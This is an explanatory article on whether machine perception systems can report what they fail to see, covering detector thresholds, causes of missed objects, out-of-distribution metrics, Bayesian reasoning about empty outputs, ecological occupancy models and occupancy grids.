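# Can machine perception systems report what they cannot see?

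## What would it mean for a machine to report what it cannot see?

Machine perception is the use of computers to turn readings from cameras, radar and other sensors into a description of the surroundings. Search drones, driverless cars and harvesting robots all rely on it. Most such systems contain an object detector, a model that lists the objects it finds in sensor data, each with a location, a class (such as "person" or "car") and a score. If a detector outputs nothing for a place, that does not by itself show that nothing is there.

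Suppose a drone photographs a courtyard from about 100 metres up. The picture shows paving, a tree, a parked van and an awning along one wall. A detector that draws boxes around people returns the picture to the operator with no boxes, which amounts to a statement that nobody is in the courtyard. Such a statement, whether explicit or implied by an empty output, is a claim of absence. Its reliability depends on how the detector reached it.

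### How a detector arrives at an empty output

The detector starts from pixels, which are numbers for brightness and colour. A neural network turns them into features, numerical summaries of what each part of the image looks like. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes one standard way of doing this. Small filters slide across the image, compute a weighted sum at each position and pass the results to further layers of filters. The weights are learned in training, after which early filters respond to edges and later ones respond to something closer to whole objects.

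*What's in the Black Box?* (Miller, Moghadam and colleagues, 2022) examines two widely used detectors, Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet, to find out where they lose objects. Both lay a dense grid of candidate boxes over the image. For a 640 by 480 pixel image, RetinaNet keeps all 163,206 boxes, while Faster R-CNN first filters its grid down to the 1,000 boxes most likely to contain an object. One component then adjusts the edges of each box to fit its contents. Another, the classifier, scores the box for every class in the training data and for "background", which covers everything else.

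The detector then discards any box that scores below the threshold for every target class. Miller and colleagues set this threshold at 0.3. The remaining boxes usually cluster around each object, and a last step keeps the highest-scoring box in each cluster and deletes those that overlap it too much. In a worked example of face detection in *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), this step reduced 60 boxes to 2.

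The detector scored thousands of boxes in the courtyard, and the picture is empty because none reached the threshold for "person". One box, over a man sitting by the tree, may have scored 0.28, but the operator never learns of it.

How many objects a detector drops this way depends on the threshold someone chose. *TRUE-Colon* (2026), a study of software that looks for polyps in the bowel, ran one detector on the same images at two thresholds. At 0.2, it found 72.0% of the labelled polyps, and 39.8% of its marks were correct. At 0.3, it found 65.1%, or about seven fewer in every hundred, and 57.7% of its marks were correct.

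Some newer detectors have a separate score for whether the object is in the image at all. SAM 3, which Meta released in November 2025, takes a short phrase such as "striped cat" and outlines every match. The model computes one "presence" score for the whole image and multiplies each candidate's own score by it (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, *SAM 3*, 2025). In the paper's tests, only results above 0.5 counted, so a candidate with a score of 0.9 in an image with a presence score of 0.4 ends at 0.36 and drops out. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the truth, SAM 3's yes-or-no decisions about presence reached 0.82, compared with 0.94 for human annotators.

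This score covers only the image, so a low score does not establish that the requested concept is absent from the scene. *Promptable Concept Segmentation from Above* (2026), which tests SAM 3 on overhead pictures, describes the score as the probability that the concept "exists anywhere in the scene". That description is too broad, because the scene includes the ground under the awning, which the image does not show.

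### Four causes of the same empty output

The operator's picture of the courtyard, with no boxes on it, could have come about in four ways:

1. True absence. Nobody is in the courtyard.
2. Not sensed. Someone is there, but the camera recorded nothing usable of them. They stood outside the frame or under the awning, covered too few pixels, or walked in after the drone took the picture.
3. Unfamiliar. The camera recorded the person, but they looked unlike the people in the training data.
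4. Plain miss. The camera recorded the person, they looked ordinary, and the detector failed to mark them anyway.

When a perception system reports only what it finds, its output is the same whether nothing happened or it missed something. Venkat and Anjali (2026) show this in a small case study, *What a gated sensing pipeline never looks at*, of an airborne system that analyses video on board and radios down only its findings. On a flight over a car park where they had staged nothing, the system correctly reported nothing. On a flight with four staged events it reported one, and after a correction to its tracking code it reported none. They used the system's logs to trace the three original misses, which had different causes. In the first, a handover between two people, the detection and tracking stage produced nothing for later stages to examine. In the second, a pickup truck had stood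 in the wrong place for the whole flight, so the system's running model of the scene had absorbed it as normal. In the third, the evidence for a parked car reached only 3.19, below the required 3.81. An operator on the ground would have received no report in any of these cases. The system transmits a regular "heartbeat", which lets the operator rule out a dead radio but not a missed event. The researchers could tell the misses apart only because they had staged the events and knew where to look.

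Of the four causes, failure to sense the person is different in kind, because no improvement to the detector can help. Imagine two courtyards that are identical except that a child sits hidden under the awning in the second. The two photographs are the same, pixel for pixel, so any score that a program computes from them, whether its designers call it confidence, presence or unfamiliarity, is also the same. A better model may make a better guess from clues, such as a pair of small shoes at the edge of the awning, but those clues have to be in the pixels, and the model will still make the same guess for any two scenes that produce the same pixels.

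To report this kind of gap, a system needs information from outside the image: where the camera was, which way it pointed, what blocked its view, and when. A different sensor can also shrink the gap. Schedl, Kurmi and Bimber built a drone that combines thermal images from along its flight path so that foliage blurs away, and it found 38 of 42 people hidden in forest. Venkat and Anjali (2026) cite this result in *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints* and note that it was achieved under narrow conditions, with the drone flying slowly at about 35 metres and people who kept still and were warmer than their surroundings.

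An input is in-distribution if it comes from the same source as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different one. In *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a standard survey, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) distinguish two ways the source can differ. A semantic shift introduces classes that were absent from training, which changes the distribution of both classes and inputs. A covariate shift changes only the distribution of inputs, because the classes stay the same but look different. In an example from *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024), a bicycle is a semantic shift for a model that was never trained on bicycles. The paper's example of a covariate shift is a model being moved to night-time scenes, even if it can recognize every object on the street.

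A change in camera height is also a covariate shift. The survey *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (2025) reports that one leading detector lost 50% of its performance and another lost 30% when researchers moved them from ground-level photographs to aerial ones.

A person in the courtyard can never be a semantic shift, because "person" is a class that the detector has learned. If they look strange because they lie under a blanket, or because the camera is straight above them, that is covariate shift. Yet Yang and colleagues describe semantic shift as the main target of research on OOD detection. Much of that research is about noticing new kinds of things, rather than familiar things that look unusual, such as a person the detector misses.

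Detectors often miss objects even when the test images come from the same source as the training images. Miller and colleagues ran their two detectors on COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, under these conditions. Of 36,335 labelled objects, Faster R-CNN missed 28.8% and RetinaNet missed 32.7%. These figures include objects that got a box with the wrong label or in slightly the wrong place. In both detectors, the most common failure was that the classifier scored a correctly placed box as background. In Faster R-CNN, the earlier filtering stage had rated the region as a likely object in every one of these cases, so the detector had picked up information about the object that the classifier then discarded.

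The same thing happens in SAM 3, which is newer than both detectors. In *SAM 3 Sees More Than It Detects*, Wu, Liu and Zhen (2026) gave the model photographs of camouflaged animals along with each animal's name. The model accepted the name on only 67% of the images. Yet an internal map, which the model computes before it applies the presence score, overlapped the animals' true outlines well (0.80 on average, where 1 is a perfect match). When the phrase "camouflaged animal" replaced the name, acceptance fell to 6% but the map hardly changed. The presence score was suppressing objects that another part of the model had located. Camouflaged animals do look unusual, though, and the difference between an unfamiliar object and a plain miss is a matter of degree.

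Sometimes even the people who ran the experiment cannot tell why a detector missed someone. In their drone study, Venkat and Anjali filmed a person who kept still, in ordinary clothes, at heights of 60 to 117 metres. The person was among a detector's 16 best candidates in 0 to 7.5% of samples, though this is a far easier test than clearing a threshold. When the person wore a bright vest, the better detector reached up to 100% at 90 metres and 95% at 60. A vest adds no pixels, so the camera had probably recorded enough for detection at those heights. But the groups were small, and clothing, pose, height and cover changed together from clip to clip, so Venkat and Anjali say they cannot separate the causes.

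Each cause has its own line of research. For true absence, a probability calculation weighs how likely a person was to be there against how likely the system was to find them. For people whom the sensors never recorded, maps of sensor coverage show which places the sensors observed and when. For unfamiliar inputs, open-set recognition classifies objects from known classes and rejects those from unknown ones, and out-of-distribution (OOD) detection flags inputs that differ from the training data. For plain misses, a run-time monitor, a separate component that checks the model during use, warns when the model's output may be wrong. Selective prediction, which lets a model abstain when its confidence is too low, applies to both unfamiliar inputs and plain misses.

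### Measuring misses and unfamiliarity

A false negative, or miss, is an object that is present but that the system does not report. Recall is the share of objects in a test set that the detector finds. Detection probability is the chance that the system reports an object under given conditions, if the object is there. Recall and detection probability are easy to confuse, but the courtyard example requires detection probability.

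One reason is that recall is an average over the contents of the test set. For *NOMAD*, Russell Bernal, Scheirer and Cleland-Huang (2023) filmed 100 people walking, lying down and hiding, from distances of 10 to 90 metres, and labelled each of 42,825 frames with the share of the body in view. All three detectors they tested became much less accurate as the distance grew or the visible share shrank, so a single recall figure for the whole collection would describe none of these conditions. The researchers also selected only frames that showed at least some part of the person, which is reasonable because annotators cannot draw a box around someone they cannot see. A fully hidden person therefore does not lower a detector's recall, although the detection probability for the courtyard has to count the child under the awning.

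Recall also depends on how closely the test data resemble the training data. In an exploratory comparison on thermal images, Venkat and Anjali measured a recall of 32.7% when frames from the same recordings appeared in both the training and test sets, and 12.3% when each recording appeared in only one set.

Two further measures are the most common in research on unfamiliar inputs. Both evaluate a score that should be higher for OOD inputs than for familiar ones. *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025) defines AUROC as the chance that the score ranks a random OOD input above a random familiar one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. FPR@95 is the share of OOD inputs that the system accepts as familiar when the threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar inputs. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026)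 explains that "positive" here means familiar, so a false positive is an OOD input that the system accepts.

The two can be far apart. For example, 20 familiar images might have unfamiliarity scores of 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 40, while five OOD images have scores of 21, 31, 37, 45 and 50.

- For AUROC, compare every OOD image with every familiar one, which makes 100 pairs. The image at 21 outranks 10 familiar images, the one at 31 outranks 15, the one at 37 outranks 18, and the last two outrank all 20. That is 83 pairs out of 100, so AUROC is 0.83.
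- For FPR@95, set the threshold at 38, which accepts 19 of the 20 familiar images. It also accepts the OOD images at 21, 31 and 37. That is three out of five, so FPR@95 is 60%.

Most of the strange images passed as familiar despite an AUROC of 0.83. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a benchmark for these methods, notes that AUROC does not depend on a threshold, while FPR@95 describes one specific threshold. A system in use has to run at some threshold, so FPR@95 is usually closer to what its operator will experience. Neither metric counts the people a detector misses. A score with a perfect AUROC of 1 would correctly rate an ordinary photograph of a person as familiar, even if the detector failed to mark the person.

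"Coverage" has three established meanings in this literature. In mapping and search, it refers to the places that the sensors observed. In selective prediction, it is the share of inputs on which the model answers, for which "answer rate" is a clearer name. In conformal prediction, a method that uses held-out labelled data to set thresholds with a guaranteed average error rate, it is how often the model's set of possible answers contains the true one. Individual papers add their own meanings, such as Venkat and Anjali's "candidate coverage", which is the share of people among the 16 best candidates. Here "coverage" alone always means sensor coverage, the places and times that the sensors observed well enough for an object to be detectable. A model that answers for every photograph of the courtyard has full coverage in the selective-prediction sense, even though the ground under the awning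 has no sensor coverage.

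## When does finding nothing show that nothing is there?

If the popular slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" were strictly true, the operator could learn nothing from an empty picture of the courtyard. The philosopher Elliott Sober argued that the slogan cannot be strictly true, and Strevens (2008), in *Objective Evidence and Absence*, restates his argument before answering it.

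Sober relies on the Law of Likelihood, under which an observation favours whichever hypothesis made it more probable, and the ratio of the two probabilities measures how strongly. Suppose a detector marks someone in 90% of courtyards that contain a person and in 5% of those that do not. A mark then favours presence by 90 to 5. The detector therefore leaves the picture empty in 10% of occupied courtyards and 95% of unoccupied ones, so an empty picture favours absence by 95 to 10. Whatever the detector's rates, if a mark is evidence of presence, an empty picture is at least weak evidence of absence.

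Finding nothing can be very weak evidence of absence. Sober's main example is the search for fossils of a form intermediate between two living species, which would support the view that the two share an ancestor. If a dig had a 1% chance of finding such a fossil when the form had existed, the probability of finding nothing would be 99% if it had existed and 100% if it had not. Finding nothing would then be evidence of absence, but too weak to justify changing one's mind. Sober therefore reads the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" as a loose warning that the evidence is often very weak.

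Strevens suggests another reading. How much a failed dig counts against the intermediate form depends on the probability of finding nothing even if the form existed. That probability depends on where the animals lived, how their remains might have fossilised and whether the expedition dug in the right place, and scientists can disagree about all of these. They agree that the failed dig is evidence of absence but not on how strong it is, so they cannot settle whether the form never existed or they have not looked hard enough. Strevens calls such evidence subjective. Finding the fossil is different, because there could be no fossil without the form, whatever scientists assume about fossilisation or where to dig.

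This view implies that finding nothing is objective evidence of absence only if the search covers everything. Strevens concedes that this may go too far, and for detectors it does, because researchers can put people in courtyards and count how many the detector marks. Nobody can run such a test with extinct animals. But the evidence from detectors still depends on side assumptions. A count made in June, with people standing in the open, gives the chance of a miss in January only if season, posture and cover make no difference.

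Strevens also sets aside expeditions that never finished digging, perhaps because the truck broke down on the way. Everyone agrees that these provide no evidence about fossils. An expedition leader would report the breakdown, but a detector's empty output does not show whether the camera ever photographed the spot.

### Putting a number on an empty picture

The Law of Likelihood compares two hypotheses. It does not give the probability that someone is in the courtyard, which also depends on the prior, the probability before the drone looked. Write π for the prior, Pd for the detection probability and Pfa for the false-alarm rate, the chance that the detector marks someone where there is nobody. An empty output can come about in two ways:

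- Someone is there and the detector misses them, with probability (1 − Pd)π.
- Nobody is there and the detector raises no false alarm, with probability (1 − Pfa)(1 − π).

The probability that someone is there despite the empty output is the first figure's share of the total:

P(present | no detection) = (1 − Pd)π / [(1 − Pd)π + (1 − Pfa)(1 − π)]

Cassady (2019), in *Bayesian Analysis of Target Detection with Enhanced Receiver Operating Characteristic*, derives the same formula for radar.

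If a detector with a Pd of 0.9 and a Pfa of 0.05 scans 1,000 courtyards, 300 of which contain one person each (π = 0.3), it misses 30 of the 300 people. It raises false alarms in 35 of the 700 unoccupied courtyards and marks nothing in the other 665. The operator receives 695 pictures with no marks, and 30 of them, about 4%, come from occupied courtyards.

Suppose that awnings and trees hide 40% of the ground. The detector has a 90% chance of marking a person in the visible 60% and no chance of marking one in the rest. If people are equally likely to be anywhere, Pd falls to 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, and the probability that someone is there when the detector marks no one rises to about 17%, although the detector has not changed. Pd would be lower still on a hot day, when people prefer the shade, or if people were hiding, because they would choose places where detection fails.

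Or suppose that the whole courtyard is in view, but the detection rate of 0.9 came from tests in good light, and at dusk the detector finds only 30% of people. If it finds nobody, the probability that someone is there falls only from 30% before the flight to 24%, so the operator has learned very little.

The prior matters too. With Pfa still at 0.05, these are the chances that someone is there after an empty output:

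| Detection probability | Prior 1% | Prior 30% | Prior 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1% | 4% | 30% |
| 0.54 | 0.5% | 17% | 66% |
| 0.3 | 0.7% | 24% | 75% |

If people almost never go to a place, even a poor detector that finds no one there leaves little doubt, but nearly all of that confidence comes from the prior, the probability assigned before the search that someone is there. When a good detector finds no one in a courtyard where a family lives, there is still a 30% chance that someone is there. Cassady calls the prior "merely a guess" and accepts 50% for an operator who knows nothing either way.

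Raising the detection threshold to reduce false alarms can make detections more reliable but empty outputs less reliable. In one of Cassady's radar examples, with a prior of 50%, the operator raises the threshold so that Pfa drops from 0.35 to 0.08 and Pd from 0.8 to 0.5. The share of detections that are real rises from 70% to 86%. With the same numbers, the formula for an empty output gives a rise from 24% to 35% in the chance that a target is there anyway.

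### Looking again

An obvious remedy for a low Pd is to look again. Cassady extends the formula to repeated looks by using the result of each look as the prior for the next, which means multiplying the probabilities of a miss. With a prior of 30%, a Pd of 0.3 and, for simplicity, no false alarms, the chance that someone is there is 23% after one empty picture, 1.2% after ten, and about 1 in 100,000 after the 30 frames in one second of video.

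That last figure is absurd for a detector that finds fewer than a third of people. The multiplication is valid only if each look fails independently, but consecutive frames show the same person in the same clothes under the same tree. Suppose a third of the people are in the open, where the detector finds them in 90% of frames, and the rest are under cover, where it never finds them. Pd for a single frame is still 0.3. But after ten empty frames the chance that someone is there is 22%, and a thousand more empty frames would not lower it.

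*Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) describes persistent misses in software that tracks objects around a vehicle. These misses persist because whether a detector finds an object depends mainly on lasting features of the object and its surroundings. The paper proposes giving each tracked object a hidden yes-or-no state, "detectable", that can carry over from one moment to the next. *Analysis and a Solution of Momentarily Missed Detection for Anchor-based Object Detectors* (2019) describes brief misses, in which a detector loses an object for a few frames but finds it in all the others. This happened in a few percent of about 8,000 video frames. Checking later frames is enough to correct a brief miss, but a new angle or a different sensor is more likely to correct a persistent one, because it changes the conditions that caused the miss.

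Shared causes of failure complicated the search for Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009 with 228 people on board. After two years of failed searches, French investigators asked a team of analysts to map where the wreck was likely to be. *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447* (Stone, Keller and colleagues, 2014) describes their method. The analysts spread the probability over 75,000 possible locations, then reduced each location's weight according to the chance that the earlier searches would have found a wreck there, which is the formula above without false alarms.

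In one of those searches, ships had listened for 31 days for the acoustic beacons on the aircraft's two flight recorders. Stone and colleagues gave each beacon a 0.8 chance of surviving the crash, and the ships a 0.9 chance of hearing a working beacon within range. The chance of hearing at least one beacon was then 0.92 if the beacons survived or failed independently, and 0.72 if they always survived or failed together. The team settled on 0.77, so every location within range kept 23% of its weight.

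The wreck lay in the area that the ships had covered. Investigators later recovered one beacon and found that it gave no signal even on a full battery, so both beacons had probably failed in the crash. The team had doubted the beacons enough to draw a second map that assumed neither worked, and the wreck lay in a high-probability part of that map. In *Response to Discussion by A. H. Welsh on the AF 447 Paper*, Stone (2014) writes that, in hindsight, it would have been better to calculate the probabilities of the wreck's location and of beacon failure together. The silence would then have been evidence partly that the wreck was elsewhere and partly that the beacons had failed. In *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, Brewer (2024) defends a related use of failed searches in geology, as a reason to investigate the assumptions behind the searches.

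Stone and colleagues were more cautious about the search for floating debris, in which aircraft and ships had found nothing for almost six days. Such a long failure seemed so unlikely that the team assumed a 70% chance that the search had been ineffective for unknown reasons, so no location could lose more than 30% of its weight, however often aircraft had flown over it.

### Knowing that one would have noticed

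Every version of the calculation needs Pd, which depends on the observer as much as on the courtyard. *Inference About Absence as a Window Into the Mental Self-Model* (Mazor, 2025) argues that human perception has the same requirement. To represent something as absent, a person must know that they would have noticed it if it were there. This requires a self-model, a simplified picture of their own perception that lets them predict what they would have sensed.

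His example is a shopper looking for a durian, a fruit with a powerful smell. The shopper smells nothing and suspects that the shop has none, but then wonders whether their nose is working. They sniff a mandarin, smell it, and become confident that there are no durians. Smelling the mandarin showed only that their nose was working, not what the shop had in stock.

A check like this tests the sensor but not the assumptions about the target. It would not help a shopper who was wrong about how strongly durians smell. The Air France searchers had a similar check when they scanned the seabed with sonar, which was evidently working because it picked up objects as small as oil drums. But no test of the ships' listening equipment could have revealed that the beacons were dead.

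Logicians call the step from "not found" to "not there" the closed-world assumption. Mazor takes it from Reiter's work on default reasoning, where failure to prove a statement counts as proof that it is false, on the assumption that any proof would have been found. For example, someone who sees no 4:10 train in a timetable can safely conclude that none runs, as long as the timetable lists every train. Anyone who reads a detector's empty output as "nobody is there" likewise assumes that the detector would have found anyone present.

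The high-threshold model, an old model of vision experiments, has a similar structure. Participants must report whether a faint pattern appeared. If it did, they detect it with probability d and answer yes. If they detect nothing, they guess yes with probability g. They therefore answer yes in d + (1 − d)g of the trials with a pattern and in g of the trials without one. The model has no term for detecting that the pattern is absent. Accuracy in trials without a pattern is 1 − g, which depends entirely on how people guess. To guess well, they need to know d, their own chance of detecting a pattern. Most researchers have abandoned the model because perception comes in degrees. Mazor points out that the graded models that replaced it keep the asymmetry, since evidence for a pattern can be very strong while evidence against one rarely is.

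In experiments, people report the absence of a pattern more slowly and less confidently than its presence, even when they are right. The gap shrinks or reverses when researchers make the pattern hard to detect by occupying people's attention instead of degrading the image. One explanation, which Mazor finds compelling, is that people can tell when their attention has lapsed but not when too little information reached their eyes. If so, they can judge whether they would have missed something only in the first case.

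Some accounts don't require a self-model. The philosopher Anna Farennikova holds that people perceive absence directly. Someone who returns to a café table and sees that their laptop is gone experiences a mismatch with what they expected, without any reasoning. Mazor replies that if a waiter were standing in front of the table, the view would also fail to match the expectation, yet the owner would not conclude that the laptop was gone, because the waiter might be blocking it. A defender of Farennikova's view could say that the expectation changes when someone is in the way. But to adjust it, the owner must know what they can see from where they stand, and that knowledge is part of a self-model.

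The heuristic account comes from a model by Gold and Shadlen, in which the brain compares neurons that respond to light with neurons that respond to darkness and goes with the stronger signal, without needing an estimate of how sensitive either group is. According to Mazor, this works only if the two groups respond symmetrically, and the brain is unlikely to have neurons for the absence of cats, because they would have to fire almost constantly. Object detectors do have a similar signal, the "background" score, but a high score does not show that nobody is there, because a person the classifier fails to recognise can score as high as bare paving.

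Mazor tested a third possibility, that people learn through experience with a task when to stop searching. Participants searched for a red dot. On the first trial, they quickly reported that it was missing from a display of blue dots, and were slower when the display also contained red squares, so they had adjusted their search before they had any experience with the task.

The evidence from confidence is less clear. Mazor, Moran and Fleming (2021), in *Stage 2 Registered Report*, predicted that people are less sure about absence because they treat it as a default. If so, similar differences should appear between a normal letter N and a flipped one, which is unexpected but has no missing feature. Across six experiments, people were slower and less confident when a shape lacked a feature, but the results as a whole counted against the default-reasoning explanation and were consistent with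 a cause in early visual processing. Low confidence about absence may therefore reveal little about self-models. An estimate of Pd is needed either way, because the formula cannot be calculated without one.

### How ecologists estimate what they miss

A surveyor who hears no toads at a pond faces the operator's problem. MacKenzie, Nichols and colleagues (2002), in *Estimating Site Occupancy Rates When Detection Probabilities Are Less Than One*, showed how to estimate the chance of a miss from the survey itself, by visiting sites several times. Let ψ be the probability that the species occupies a site, and p the chance of detecting it on one visit if it does. Five visits might produce the record 01010, where 1 stands for a detection. The species must be there, so the probability of this record is ψ(1 − p)p(1 − p)p(1 − p). The record 00000 has two possible explanations, five misses or a site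 without the species, and its probability is the sum of both:

ψ(1 − p)⁵ + (1 − ψ)

Multiplying these probabilities across all sites gives the probability of the whole survey's results, and a computer finds the values of ψ and p that maximize it. Records like 01010 allow the method to separate ψ from p. The model assumes that the species was present throughout the survey, so each zero in such a record is a known miss.

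MacKenzie and colleagues tested this on data from volunteers who listened for frogs and toads at wetlands in Maryland, three minutes at a time, after sundown. The volunteers heard American toads at 10 of 29 sites, or 34%, over an average of about nine visits per site. The model's estimate of the true figure was 49%, with a standard error of about 13 points. That is roughly 14 sites, so toads were probably present at about four of the 19 sites where volunteers heard none. For the spring peepers, a small frog species, the volunteers' figure was 83% and the model's was 85%. Peepers were easy enough to detect that sites where volunteers heard none usually had none.

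The method needs more visits when p is low. In simulations with five or more visits, the estimates were reasonably unbiased when p was at least 0.3. With only two visits, p had to be at least 0.5. When p is below 0.15 and there are fewer than seven visits, MacKenzie and colleagues advise distrusting any estimate that puts the species at nearly every site. With so little information, the model can hardly distinguish a site without the species from one where surveyors missed it.

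Occupancy estimation has become part of ecologists' standard tool kit, according to *Improving occupancy estimation when two types of observational error occur* (Miller, 2011). A drone over a courtyard would break several of the original model's assumptions. The model assumes there are no false detections, but object detectors produce them, a problem Miller's later work addresses. It also assumes that no site gains or loses the species during the survey. *Applied Raptor Ecology* gives the example of birds of prey that leave after their nest fails. Later visits find nothing, which biases the estimate of p, so the model overestimates how many sites the birds occupy. A follow-up model, in *Estimating site occupancy, colonization, and local extinction* (2003), also estimates how often a species arrives at sites and disappears from them, but people can enter and leave a courtyard within minutes.

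Persistent misses are harder to correct. The model estimates p from sites where the species was detected at least once. If the toads at some ponds never call, those ponds produce only zeros, and the model cannot distinguish them from ponds without toads. The model can account for differences between sites with measurable causes, such as habitat or air temperature, but MacKenzie and colleagues leave differences with unknown causes to later work. Similarly, the drone cannot detect a person who lies under the awning during every pass, and more passes along the same route would not change the estimate.

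## Can a system tell which places its sensors did not see?

A program that has the camera's position and direction and a rough three-dimensional model of the courtyard can work out which ground the camera cannot see. If the straight line from the camera to a patch of ground passes through the awning, the camera did not see that patch. Roboticists have built maps on this principle since the 1980s. Unseen places have the clearest remedy of the four causes of an empty output, but it fails when later software discards the map or when the sensor saw less than its designers assumed.

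### Occupancy grids

Hans Moravec and Alberto Elfes developed the occupancy grid at Carnegie Mellon University in the mid-1980s for robots that navigated by sonar. A sonar sensor sends out a pulse of sound and times the echo. When an echo comes back from three metres away, the grid records that something is probably there and that the space in between is probably clear, because otherwise an echo would have come back sooner.

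It divides the ground into cells and holds, for each one, the probability that something solid fills it. Every cell starts at 0.5, which stands for "unknown". A sensor model, a rule that turns readings into probabilities, then treats the cells along each beam in three ways:

- Cells that the beam crossed become more likely to be free.
- The cell where the beam ended becomes more likely to be occupied.
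- Cells beyond that point keep their old value, because the beam never reached them.

To add up evidence from many readings, the grid stores each probability p as log-odds, L = ln(p / (1 − p)). A probability of 0.5 has log-odds of 0, likely occupied cells are positive and likely free cells are negative. Each reading then takes one addition:

new L = old L + ln(q / (1 − q))

Here q is the probability that the sensor model gives the cell on the strength of the new reading alone. (If the grid starts from a value other than 0.5, the update also subtracts the log-odds of that value, so as not to count it again with every reading.)

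Take a courtyard of 15 cells with a laser scanner at its left edge. The scanner sends one beam along each row and does this three times. A crate fills cell 4 of row A, and a water barrel fills cell 1 of row C. Row B is open, but a cat sits in cell 3 during the third scan. Suppose that q is 0.3 for a cell that the beam crosses, which adds −0.85, and 0.8 for the cell where it ends, which adds 1.39. After three scans the probabilities are:

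| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row A | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| Row B | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Row C | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Five cells are still at exactly 0.50, one behind the crate and four behind the barrel. A person crouching in any of them would not have changed the readings. An operator with this grid can tell that the sensors did not observe a third of the courtyard, which an empty list of detections would not show.

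A single probability can hardly distinguish conflicting evidence from no evidence. In the cat example, two beams crossed cell 3 of row B and one ended there, so its log-odds are −0.85 − 0.85 + 1.39 = −0.31 and its probability is 0.42. That is close to the 0.50 of a cell that no beam reached, although the laser measured this one three times. The difference matters because a cell with conflicting readings needs another look from the same place, while a cell with no readings needs a look from somewhere else. The simplest fix is to store a count of readings beside each probability.

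### Silence from outside the field of view

An occupancy grid holds an estimate for each place. Tracking software holds one for each object, in the form of a probability spread over the positions where that object might be. Engineers call a scan that finds nothing "negative information". LeGrand and Ferrari (2020), in *The Role of Bounded Fields-of-View and Negative Information in Finite Set Statistics*, work out how to use it when the sensor's field of view is far smaller than the area of interest. For an object that the sensor did not detect, the update is:

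p(x | not detected) ∝ (1 − 1_S(x) · p_D(x)) · p(x)

Here p(x) is the probability of position x before the scan, and p_D(x) is the detection probability there. S is the field of view, which depends on the sensor's position, direction and zoom. The term 1_S(x) equals 1 inside S and 0 outside. The formula applies the previous section's absence formula to each position, assuming no false alarms. Outside the field of view the bracket equals 1, so the scan does not change the weight of those positions.

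The sign ∝ means that the weights still need rescaling to add up to 1, which raises the probability for places the camera did not see. Suppose one person is certainly somewhere in the courtyard, with a 20% chance of being in each of five equal parts, and the camera covers two parts with a detection probability of 0.9. If it detects nobody, the weight of each covered part drops to 2% and the other three keep 20%. Those weights add up to 64%, so after rescaling, each covered part has a 3% chance of holding the person and each unseen part has 31%. If there was only a 30% chance that anyone was there, each unseen part goes from 6% to 6.7%.

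In both cases, an empty picture is no evidence that the unseen ground is safe unless we make a further assumption. For example, if we assume that people in courtyards gather in groups, then seeing no one in the visible part suggests that no one is in the hidden part.

Negative information is difficult to apply at the edge of the field of view. Trackers often describe an object's likely position as a sum of bell curves, each with a centre, a spread and a weight. A quick method is to discard every curve whose centre lies inside the field of view and keep the rest. But a curve centred just outside the edge may have nearly half its probability on ground that the camera did observe, and this method treats all of it as unseen. LeGrand and Ferrari's algorithm splits any curve that straddles the edge into narrower ones and repeats this until the pieces follow the boundary closely. Each split adds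 a small error, but in their experience the algorithm finishes well before those errors dominate. They used it to decide where to point a sensor when there were up to 100 possible targets.

### How unseen ground turns into empty ground

Much software doesn't keep the information that these methods need. LeGrand and Ferrari point out that trackers typically end an object's track once they estimate that it has left the field of view. That does no harm if the view covers the whole area of interest, but a tracker on a drone that sees one corner of a village at a time would drop the tracks of everyone in the other corners.

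Laser scanners on cars have a similar problem. Their usual output is a point cloud, a list of the positions where beams hit something. A region without points may be open road that hundreds of beams crossed, or it may lie behind a lorry. In *What You See Is What You Get*, Hu, Ziglar, Held and Ramanan (2020) argue that treating a scan as a collection of points destroys the information about free space. They recovered it by tracing each beam from the scanner to the point it hit, much as Moravec and Elfes did, and gave the resulting visibility map to a detector as an extra input. This made a leading detector significantly more accurate on nuScenes, a standard collection of driving data. Distinguishing free space from unknown space therefore helps a system find objects as well as report its limits.

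Hu and colleagues also examined the common practice of pasting copies of cars and pedestrians into recorded scans to give a detector more training examples. Some copies land behind walls, where no beam could have reached them. This mistake can be found by tracing the beams, but not from the point cloud alone. Tracing requires the scanner's position for every beam, so it is no longer possible once software merges several scans into one cloud and discards those positions.

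A list of detections holds even less. Had Venkat and Anjali's airborne system sent the outline of the ground in each picture, with a time, along with its findings, the operator would have known where the camera had looked. (This would not have revealed the three events it missed, all of which happened in view.)

Combining several sensors can make matters worse. Suppose drone A watches the eastern half of a village and gives a 90% probability that a certain person is there. Drone B has only seen the western half and has no track of this person, so its software stores a probability of 0.1%. A common way to merge such estimates, called generalized covariance intersection, raises each probability to a power that reflects its weight, multiplies the results and normalizes them. With equal weights, the merged probability is 9%, because the method treats drone B's lack of data as evidence that the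 person is absent. If drone B had stored zero, the merged probability would also be zero. Gao, Battistelli and Chisci (2019), in *Fusion of labeled RFS densities with minimum information loss*, explain that this multiplication tends to make the merged estimate vanish outside the area that all the sensors cover.

A weighted average does better, at 45%, but it still treats drone B's lack of a view of the eastern half as evidence that nobody is there. It also fails when drone A alone has seen one person and drone B alone has seen another. Each drone gives zero probability to both people existing together, so the average is zero too. Gao and colleagues avoid both problems by grouping objects according to whether one sensor or several could observe them, then merging each group separately. Drone A's 90% would then remain unchanged, because drone B could not see the eastern half. They tested the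 method in simulations.

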